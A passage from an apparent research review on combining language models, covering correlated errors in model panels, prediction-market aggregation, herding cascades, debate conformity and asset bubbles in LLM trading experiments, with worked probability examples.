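Adding more answers shrinks only the last term. In the median model, A made up 91% of the variance, so thirty copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies' answers to each question had been centred on the truth.

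For any given question, the copies' individual errors were practically uncorrelated, so averaging brought the group close to the model's mean answer, as expected in theory. That mean was usually far from the truth. After three rounds of debate in teams of five, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error the copies shared was practically unchanged.

Part of the shared error was that every model overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. But a straight-line fit to this pattern explained only about a sixth of A. The rest differs from question to question, so an operator can't remove it with a general correction. The models were small and had little room to reason, and stronger ones may do better.

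### Panels of different models

One remedy is to use different models instead of copies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

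The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their own error rates but erred independently, the panel was right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

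Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Keeping one judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

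Some of these shared errors may come from the questions themselves, because people disagree about many of them and the majority view isn't always the only sensible one. But this disagreement can't explain all of the shared errors, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

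The vote still did much better than the average model, which scored about 0.75. Four of the fifteen models beat the vote, but an operator who doesn't know which four might reasonably prefer it. Finding out requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, because a mistake that many models share can do more damage than a high error rate. If 40% of models get a calculation right and the other 60% each make a different mistake, the right answer wins the vote. But it loses if the 60% all give the same plausible wrong answer.

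### Questions that every model gets wrong

No method of choosing among the members' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) calls the share of such questions β. The accuracy of any vote, or of any program that picks one model's answer, therefore cannot exceed 1 − β. The 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was about 5.2% and the limit on accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

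The correlation between pairs of models can't reveal β. Imagine two pools of three models, in which every model is wrong half the time:

- In pool X, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the others.
- In pool Y, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on each of the others.

In both pools, any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as independent models would be, so the correlation is 0 and the effective number is 3. But a majority vote is right 75% of the time in X and 25% in Y, and β is 25% in X and 0 in Y.

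In large pools the problem tends to go one way. Suppose that on a share π of the questions every model fails, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is

β = π + (1 − π)α^m

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, ten models will all fail on 5% of the questions, and so will a thousand, even though the correlation between any two is only 0.17. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the measured correlations, and it predicted that all 67 models would miss the same 2.1% or so of the mathematics problems, less than half the real figure. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but got worse as the pool grew. The size of the gap is uncertain because seventeen problems is a small number, but a smaller test on programming problems showed a similar gap.

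Question format also matters. When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, they never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the options, they all missed the same ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess right, which raises the cap without adding knowledge that a vote could use.

Every model may also miss a question because the question is flawed. Manrique and colleagues found that some of the hardest items in the Colombian test referred to a document the models hadn't been given, and one had contradictory figures in an answer option.

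### When a mixture of models helps

Several studies do find gains from combining models, mostly when the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's experiments, three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. A majority vote of three models that differed more in accuracy scored about 10 points below the best of the three on the same hard test. In Fermi estimation, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of the five, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

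*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups chosen without regard to it. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, but only by 0.2 to 4.3 per hundred.

Forecasting results are similar. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best way to allocate a fixed number of samples always uses more than one model. Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest model to replace because its forecasts differed most from the rest. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models chosen to represent different patterns of behaviour beat a vote of all 25 on two forecasting tests. Picking the most dissimilar models didn't reliably help, presumably because a model can differ from the others by forecasting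 badly.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models should be weighted for the independence of their errors. Fifteen models gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven used logistic regression on 160 older questions to set each model's weight, then tested the result on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and practically none with its accuracy.

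Douven scored the forecasts by their average squared distance from the outcome, so lower is better. The learned weights scored 0.241, better than every individual model and far better than the plain average, which scored 0.313. But a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, only slightly worse than the learned weights. A neural network trained on the same data scored 0.264, which was better than every individual model but worse than the constant 0.5. With only 94 questions, these results show that the models' errors contain usable structure, but they hardly show that the models forecast well together.

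Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can buy so little. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims, so about half of each model's errors are shared. If one is replaced with a model from another family that also accepts 20% of false claims, and the correlation falls to 0.26, the shared figure drops to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims at that same correlation, the shared figure is 9.5%, and most of the improvement is lost.

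Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. When they used a second method to read the verdicts, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer should therefore choose diverse models when they are equally accurate, but shouldn't give up much accuracy for diversity.

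### Why stakes don't correct a shared error

A market is supposed to improve on a vote by moving wealth to the traders who were right. This doesn't help if all of them were wrong in the same way. Let q be the probability that a perfect forecaster would give, and let trader i believe

p_i = q + d + u_i

where d is an error that all traders share and u_i is the trader's own. In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs, and the weights add up to 1, so

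p_m = q + d + Σ w_i u_i

Settlement changes the weights w_i and can shrink the last term. It can't touch d, which is the same whatever the weights are.

In the extreme case, every trader gives a probability of 0.9 to statements that turn out true only half the time. The price is 0.9 and nobody wants to trade at it, so no wealth changes hands, however often the market is wrong. The guarantee on log loss still holds, because the market does exactly as well as its best trader. A trader who didn't share the error could profit over time by selling at 0.9, but this market has no such trader.

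A subsidized market maker does penalize the traders, but not usefully. If it opens each question at 0.50 with b = 100, traders who push the price to 0.90 lose about 51 per question on average. They all become poorer until they can hardly move the price, which then stays near the operator's opening guess. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, the traders carried their gains and losses across 50 questions, and the market still did no better than one copy.

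Adding a trader with different errors can improve the price, but that trader may lose nearly all its wealth, and with it its influence, as bets are settled. Suppose half the wealth belongs to copies of a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 or 0.2. The other half belongs to a model with independent errors that is right 75% of the time and reports 0.75 or 0.25. The average log loss is 0.50 for the first model alone and 0.56 for the second. At equal weights, the price has a lower loss than either, 0.47. But the first model's wealth grows by about 6% per question relative to the second's, so after a hundred questions the second has about 0.2% of the total. The price is then nearly the same as the first model's report, and its loss has risen to 0.50.

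Settlement therefore rewards accuracy, not independence itself. A trader could profit from its independence by combining its own evidence with the price, but the Kelly bettors in this example ignore the information in the price. Nine of the fifteen models in Douven's regression received negative weights, meaning that the forecast moved away from their predictions. Wealth can't be negative, so a market could use such a model only through another trader that had learned to bet against it.

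A logical inductor eventually includes each efficient program among its traders, so some trader can profit from any shared error that an efficient program can predict, and only the other shared errors last. A market of learning algorithms or language models has only the traders its designer put in. If they all learned from similar data, there may be no trader who could profit from their shared mistake.

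Even that trader would need somebody to settle the bets correctly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three language models as a panel for settling prediction-market questions. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by about 1 point, compared with the roughly 9 points expected if their errors had been independent. If the models that settle the bets share a mistake with the models that trade, the market will pay the traders who make it and take money from the one who doesn't.

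## Herding: when members copy one another

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without any contact. Members with independent information can also make the same mistake through herding, in which a member gives its own information too little weight because of what it has seen others do. In the best-known theoretical model of herding, every member reasons correctly, yet the group stops learning after a few choices.

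### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, studied people who decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. He showed that even people who choose as well as they can will copy others instead of using their own information, which makes the group do worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, published a simpler model of the same effect. An informational cascade is a run of choices in which each member copies earlier ones and adds no new information.

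Suppose the members of a group say one at a time whether a statement is true. Before anyone answers, it is equally likely to be true or false. Each member has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier members' choices but not their signals. When the evidence is balanced, a member follows its own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) use this rule in their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

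The first member follows its own signal. So does the second, because even if its signal conflicts with the first, the two only cancel out. Everyone can therefore infer the first two signals from the first two choices. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced again and the third member is in the same position as the first. If they agree, their lead of two starts a cascade. The third member copies them whatever its own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth member faces the same evidence and copies too, as does every member after that.

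Two signals are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If they disagree, the process starts again. The probability that the cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

A thousand members deciding in turn end up on the right answer 84% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five members who decide separately. This figure doesn't depend on how many members follow, because on average only three or four reveal their signals before a cascade begins. If all thousand decided separately, the majority would almost never be wrong.

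The exact figure depends on what members do when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues they toss a coin, so the second member sometimes copies the first, and about 25% of cascades are wrong. Cascades are also fragile. A member with an opposing signal still calculates a 70% chance that the group is right, so it copies. One more public opposing signal of the same quality would balance that member's evidence, and it would go back to following its own signal, even if a thousand others had already chosen.

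If members could see one another's signals as well as their choices, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would become almost certain of the right answer. If that isn't possible, an operator can at least delay the copying. When the first eleven members answer without seeing one another's choices, and later members see all eleven, the group ends up right about 95% of the time instead of 84%.

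### What a price changes

A market with the same members and signals does not produce this cascade. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that when traders are uncertain only about how news affects an asset's value, price changes prevent herding.

Let q be the price of a contract on the statement, and suppose the market maker sets q to the probability implied by all earlier trades. A trader with a favourable signal values the contract at

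0.7q / ( 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) )

which is always more than q, as long as q is between 0 and 1. With an unfavourable signal, 0.3 and 0.7 change places and the value is always less than q. So each trader buys or sells according to its own signal, everyone can infer that signal from the trade, and the price continues to improve.

In the following example the statement is true, but the first two members have misleading signals.

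| Member | Own signal | Choice in a sequential vote | Price after the member trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | 0.30 |
| 2 | False | False | 0.16 |
| 3 | True | False | 0.30 |
| 4 | True | False | 0.50 |
| 5 | True | False | 0.70 |
| 6 | True | False | 0.84 |

The third member assigns the statement a 30% chance of being true in both systems. It votes "false" like the others because 30% is below one half, but it buys in the market because 30% is above the price of 0.16. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) gives the same prices if every trader has enough money to move the price all the way to its own estimate.

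The Kelly bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed can't herd, because they learn nothing from the price. In the cautious variant, traders give some weight to the price, but this does no harm on a single question if they all give it the same weight. Each trader stakes less, but still in the direction of its own information, and the price that balances purchases and sales is still the wealth-weighted average of their original beliefs.

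### Prices that move too slowly

In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding returns when the market maker is also unsure whether there has been any news. If there has been none, purchases are noise, so the market maker raises the price cautiously after each one. A trader who has received a signal knows that there is news, and that earlier traders were probably acting on it.

In an experiment described below, for example, the market maker thinks there is a 15% chance of news. If there is news, the asset is worth either 0 or 100, and 95% of traders have a signal that is right 70% of the time. Two purchases raise the price from 50 to about 58. A trader with an unfavourable signal knows that the two buyers were probably informed, so it values the asset at about 69. It should therefore buy, and its purchase reveals nothing about its signal. Avery and Zemsky add that such herding need not distort the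 price, because the market maker gives little weight to trades made during it.

An LMSR market maker can create the same gap, even though it doesn't estimate whether trades are informed, if traders have too little money to move the price far. Suppose b = 100, each trader has $20, and each spends all of it whenever it expects a profit. Two purchases raise the price from 0.50 to 0.66. A third trader with an unfavourable signal puts the probability at 0.70, so it also buys, raising the price to 0.73. A fourth trader with an unfavourable signal will then sell. The herd lasts for one trade, whereas in a sequential vote it would have lasted forever.

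In a logical inductor, all traders trade at the same time. Some may copy past prices, but if this kept useful information out of the price for long, another trader could profit by trading on that information. A sequential vote or a debate lacks this correction because a member who disagrees with the majority gets no extra reward for being right.

### Language models in a trading experiment

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested whether language models herd when they trade. It repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In each round, eight traders take one turn each to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset is worth 0 or 100, and each trader gets a white or blue signal that indicates which, with 70% accuracy. Before seeing the signal, the trader states what it would do for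 each colour, which shows whether the signal affects its choice.

The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on the good signal and sell on the bad one.

| | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions, news certain | 46% | 61% |
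| Rational decisions, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Cascades | about 20% | 9% with certain news, 0% with uncertain news |

The models therefore herded much less than the professionals. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the trend. In one round, sales had pushed the price down to about 16, and a model chose to buy even if its signal was bad. Its explanation was that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset was worth 30. If it had taken the earlier sales into account, it would have valued the asset at about 7.

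The models appear to have made this mistake often, since in nearly two thirds of their explanations they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone. This makes the 97% less impressive than it sounds. When news was uncertain, copying would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never copied. When Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt whenever copying was best, the models' average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Even then, they copied in only 47% of decisions, although copying was best in 82%.

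Galanis's agents showed a similar weakness in his puzzles, where they often failed to infer from the price what others knew. A market of such traders is safe from cascades partly because they learn too little from one another.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. With green for good and red for bad, the results were much the same as with white and blue. With red for good and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions were exactly backwards, all of them made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Llama 3 ignored its signals more often. In one round it would have bought at a price of 99 on a bad signal, partly because others had bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected. A label that contradicts a habit from training can thus cause correlated errors across all copies of a model, and can also cause some models to herd.

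### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found much more herding in a different task. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several separate copies of this market, so they could see whether the same songs succeeded each time.

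In the new version, the agents were copies of a language model with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend them. Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models, with 17 separate worlds for each:

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendations. Their choices served as a measure of each song's own appeal.
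- In eight worlds, 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order.
- In another eight worlds, 720 agents saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

The counts changed what the agents recommended in every model. Their choices differed from those of agents who saw no counts, and this difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was on average about nine times as large as it had been for people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs came first. The first 30 agents had a lasting influence. When popular songs came first, these agents' recommendations predicted later success better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models.

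People in Music Lab had partly corrected early mistakes. In 15 of 16 worlds, the ranking by downloads was closer to the songs' own appeal in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement, and when popular songs came first the average change was close to zero. In a longer experiment, the models might have corrected some of their early mistakes.

More capable models herded less. When popular songs were at the top, the rank correlation between models' scores on a general ability index and their divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as much. Three of the five reasoning models also varied slightly less between worlds than people did. But the more capable models weren't reliably better at correcting themselves by returning to the songs' own appeal.

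The comparison with people is loose because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to try exactly four songs, whereas people could choose how many to sample. The comparison between agents that saw counts and agents that didn't is much stronger, because everything else was the same.

The counts also left out how many agents had read a song and rejected it. An agent could recommend only songs it had picked from the list, so a song could lead simply because more agents had tried it. When agents could try 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear.

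### Why the two studies differ

Hansen and Lee found that models herd less than people, while the song recommendation study found that they herd more. Only Hansen and Lee's experiment had a price, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. Copying usually becomes less attractive as a popular asset gets more expensive, so Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50 whatever the traders did. In this version, which is essentially the cascade model, copying was the best choice in about a third of decisions, but the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

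Incentives don't explain the difference either, at least not the kind that a prompt can describe. Only the traders could earn money, but the results barely changed when Hansen and Lee told the models that the currency was worthless or that each unit was worth a million pounds. Weaker models in the trading study are also an unlikely explanation, because weaker models herded more in the song study.

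A more likely explanation is that the trading task had a correct answer and an easy way to estimate it. The prompt gave each trader a signal and its accuracy, from which a model could calculate a value of 70 or 30, and the model usually relied on that value alone. A song has no correct rating, and its title gives a model little reason to choose it, so the recommendation count is the most usable number in the prompt. If this is right, models rely on whichever evidence is easiest to use, whether it comes from their own signal or from other members.

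Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, provide some evidence that models copy one another. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, showed it a peer's answer, and asked again. The peer's answer was the one the model had rated second most likely. The model changed its answer 9% of the time on school science questions, 58% on graduate-level science questions, and 61% to 69% on two sets of opinion questions. It was most likely to switch when it had little confidence in its own answer and rated the peer's answer as plausible.

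Nobody has varied the price, the private signal and the type of question separately in one experiment. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite another study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. They conclude that the evidence on herding is mixed and that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Traders in those markets have their own private analysis and can also read many other people's opinions, so neither experiment shows which behaviour would dominate there.

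### Herding that comes from the prompt

Some reported herding may be a product of how researchers word their prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour from papers published up to May 2026. Given the instructions from these simulations, six recent models correctly identified what was being tested 65.2% of the time. A model that recognizes a famous conformity experiment might reproduce its result because it has read about it.

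The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards a particular behaviour. One prompt, for example, told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views. The 50.6% figure is less reliable, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and often flagged harmless descriptions of an agent's personality.

The audit also reran a herding experiment by Cho and colleagues. In the original, an agent read how many others had chosen each answer, while in the rerun, agents discussed the question and the tested agent had to infer the others' opinions from the conversation. Herding fell in the rerun, and in some conditions it disappeared. Overall, the odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original.

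The rerun removed the count and added a discussion at the same time, so it doesn't show that recognition was the cause. A count is also a clearer statement of what the majority thinks, and Cho and colleagues had already found that presentation matters. Agents switched more often when they read the opposing answers first, or when each answer came with reasons.

Recognition also explains the trading results poorly. If the models had been reproducing the textbook answer from cascade theory, they would have copied when the price was fixed, but they almost never did. Swapping the colours showed that wording can change the results, but in that case the models were misreading their own signals.

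The song experiment is more exposed to the objection because Music Lab is well known and the counts were explicit. However, nothing in the prompt told agents to prefer popular songs, and earlier agents had generated the counts. The differences between models are also evidence against the objection. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that newer models recognized experiments more often than the older ones used in a pilot. If recognition caused the herding, we would expect the most capable models to herd most, but they herded least.

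The objection matters most to researchers who use language models to learn about people. For someone who runs a group of models, the prompt is part of the system. If models copy the majority when they see a vote count, showing them one will produce herding, whatever the reason for the copying. The operator can therefore reduce herding by changing what members see.

### Conformity in debates

A debate between language models meets two of the conditions for a cascade, because members see one another's answers and no price makes agreement more expensive. But members also exchange arguments, which can reveal the evidence behind an answer. In the cascade model, seeing that evidence would prevent the group from getting stuck. Whether a debate helps therefore depends on whether good arguments persuade members more than bad ones do.

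A simple calculation makes this precise. Suppose a share x of members has the right answer and each member hears one other member chosen at random. Let c be the chance that a wrong member switches after hearing the right answer, and m the chance that a right member switches after hearing a wrong one. After one exchange, the share with the right answer changes by

x(1 − x)(c − m)

The debate improves the average answer only if c is greater than m, however many members were right at the start. With x = 0.7, c = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the share of members who are right falls from 70% to 67.9% in one exchange and keeps falling in later ones, so a majority that starts out right can end up wrong.

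Hashemi and colleagues review several experiments that bear on c and m. Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Peers who agreed on a wrong answer caused more harmful changes than peers who agreed on the right answer caused helpful ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy because agents abandon correct answers. But Du and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that debate made models' answers more factual, so it can either raise or lower accuracy.

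Making models less responsive to their peers only partly solves the problem, because it lowers both c and m. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), which Hashemi and colleagues also review, compared ways of reducing conformity in 23 models. Methods that helped models resist wrong peers generally made them less likely to learn from right ones. Letting models reason improved both resistance and learning on questions whose answers they could derive, presumably because they could check the arguments. The trade-off remained on tests of obscure facts and graduate-level science.

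In a seven-agent task with some misinformation, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents with more connections agreed sooner but were at greater risk of settling confidently on a wrong answer. Agreement at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as Fortuna and Bertalanič also found in the debates they ran.

An operator can keep the answers that members gave before the debate and compare them with their final answers, on questions whose correct answers are known, to measure how often members switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If more switches were harmful than helpful, a vote on the first answers may well be the better aggregate, and it also takes less compute.

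## Bubbles: when members bet on the price instead of the truth

In a bubble, members may know the right answer and have good reason to ignore it, unlike members of a herd, who neglect their own information but are still trying to find the right answer. A bubble is a sustained rise of a price above fundamental value, driven by expectations about the price itself. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth based only on its payments, not on what others may pay for it later.

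Suppose a share pays 1 on average in each of 15 periods and is then worthless. Leaving interest aside, its fundamental value is 15 at the start and falls by 1 each period. Someone who pays 20 for it can expect to gain only by selling it to a buyer who pays more. In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published results from laboratory markets of this kind. Participants knew what the share might pay and how long the market would last, so they could work out its value. Prices still rose well above that value and then crashed. When bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next.

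In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran nineteen similar markets in which people traded a share whose value stayed at 14. The average price typically differed from that value by about 21.

### How a shared error confirms itself

Bubbles require members who gain by predicting one another. Members can gain this way by reselling, because the profit from a quick sale depends on what the next buyer believes, or by earning a reward for predicting the price. Cars Hommes and colleagues isolated the effect of such a reward in an experiment published in 2008, and *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models.

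The six participants do not trade. In each period they forecast the next price of a share that pays 3 per period on average, while money in the bank earns 5%. A computer then sets the current price:

p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

An investor who puts p in the bank has 1.05p one period later, and one who spends p on the share expects to have the forecast price plus 3. The rule sets p so that these two amounts are equal. The fundamental value is 60, because 60 in the bank also earns 3 per period. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60.

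Now suppose all six participants forecast 100 in every period. The price is then 103/1.05, or about 98, so the forecasts are 40 above the fundamental value but only about 2 above the price. Participants are paid for how close their forecasts are to the price. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the pay falls with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. A forecast of 100 therefore earns about 1,200. If one participant forecasts 60 instead, the price is about 92 and that participant earns nothing. A participant who knows the other five will forecast 100 earns the most by forecasting 97.7.

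Subtracting 60 from both sides of the rule shows how much of a shared error survives:

p − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, only about 5% of the error disappears each period, so about half remains after 14 periods.

Participants who extrapolate can widen the gap between price and value. They have seen prices only up to the previous period, so they must project any growth two periods ahead. If the gap has been growing by 10% per period and everyone projects that rate, it is next multiplied by 1.1²/1.05, an increase of about 15%. If they then project 15%, it grows by 26%. If the gap has been growing by exactly 5%, it continues at that rate and every forecast is correct, which economists call a rational bubble.

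A shared error doesn't sustain itself when a contract will soon settle at 0 or 1, because a trader who sells the contract when it is overpriced gains on average, whatever the others believe. This protection weakens when settlement is late or never comes, because the trader may have to buy the contract back at a price the others set.

### Language models in asset markets

Henning and colleagues had twenty copies of one language model trade shares with one another. Each share paid 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 after 30 periods, so a share was worth 14 throughout. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically kept the price within 1 of that value. GPT-3.5 did worst of the six models, with a typical error of about 5, which was still far smaller than people's. The price in its market rose steadily without crashing,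 while Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the value. When all six models traded in one market, the price stayed near 14 in two runs out of three and formed a bubble in the third.

Saxena and colleagues found much larger bubbles using the forecasting experiment. They tested 15 models in markets that ran for 50 periods, usually with six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

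| Participants | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average peak price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO 3 7B Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 425 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 255 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 430 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 145 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 790 | 204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 187 |
| Ten other models | 6 to 20 each | 0% | 95 or less | 58 to 76 |

The largest bubbles might have grown further, since the experiment did not accept forecasts above 1,000 and the price therefore could not exceed 955.

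Three of the ten models without bubbles (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it. Most of the other seven made biased forecasts but extrapolated too cautiously to start a bubble. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of intermediate ability, which can project accelerating growth but do not calculate what the share is worth. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in all 20 markets when it reasoned before answering and in none of 40 when it did not. Telling the non-reasoning version to look for accelerating trends produced bubbles in 52% of markets.

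Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. About half of 50 markets with the same six models produced a bubble, although only two of the six formed bubbles on their own. In 12% of the markets, the bubble came late, after a fairly calm first half. The price rose well above 650, which could not have happened if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, both in the group, had kept forecasting 60.

To see how Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini adapt, the researchers placed each of them in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting a price of 60, earned too little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash worked out what the other participants would forecast. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, and made the bubbles sharper. After a peak, the price halved in about 5.9 periods, compared with 8.6 in markets with only Qwen. GPT-5 Mini adapted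 more cautiously and earned only 320 points, but the bubbles took longer to form.

Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the pricing rule, which was not in its instructions. It probably knew the rule from descriptions of the 2008 experiment in its training data, which gave it an unfair advantage. But memory doesn't explain the bubbles in general, since Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing the experiment. Switching to the trend was the sensible choice, given how participants were paid. A participant who knows the share is worth 60 cannot profit from that knowledge while five others expect 500.

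In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models over 20 trading periods, again using a share worth 14. They told the models that the share was always worth exactly 14. Six models kept the price within about 0.6 of that value. The typical error was above 10 in markets of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 0.2 in markets of the newer Llama 3.3 70B.

The agents also forecast prices, and their forecasts extrapolated recent returns. After a 10% gain in one period, agents expected the return over the next ten periods to be 4 to 6 percentage points higher, although the share's value never changed. When the price was above 14, their notes more often described buying an overpriced share to resell it. A language model scored the notes for this reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores were about 0.2 higher in those periods. Some agents apparently knew they were in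 a bubble and planned to sell before the others.

Ouyang and Sui enlarged or shrank the bubbles by adding a few instructions to the agents' prompts. The figures they report, which appear to be average prices, were 16.96 with the ordinary prompt, 22.02 when agents were encouraged to ride the bubble, 15.44 when they were discouraged from riding it, and 14.73 when they were told not to extrapolate. A prompt that made agents more afraid of losses came closest to 14, at 14.09. Adding a cautious bias seems to have worked better than removing an optimistic one, although an average near 14 can hide prices that were too high at some times and too low at others. For about half of the twenty habits of thought they tested, neither encouraging nor discouraging the habit had a clear effect.

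### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they define "bubble" differently. Saxena and colleagues set the threshold at five times the fundamental value and found no bubbles in GPT-4o Mini's markets, though prices there peaked on average 58% above the fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble, and by that standard these markets had bubbles too.

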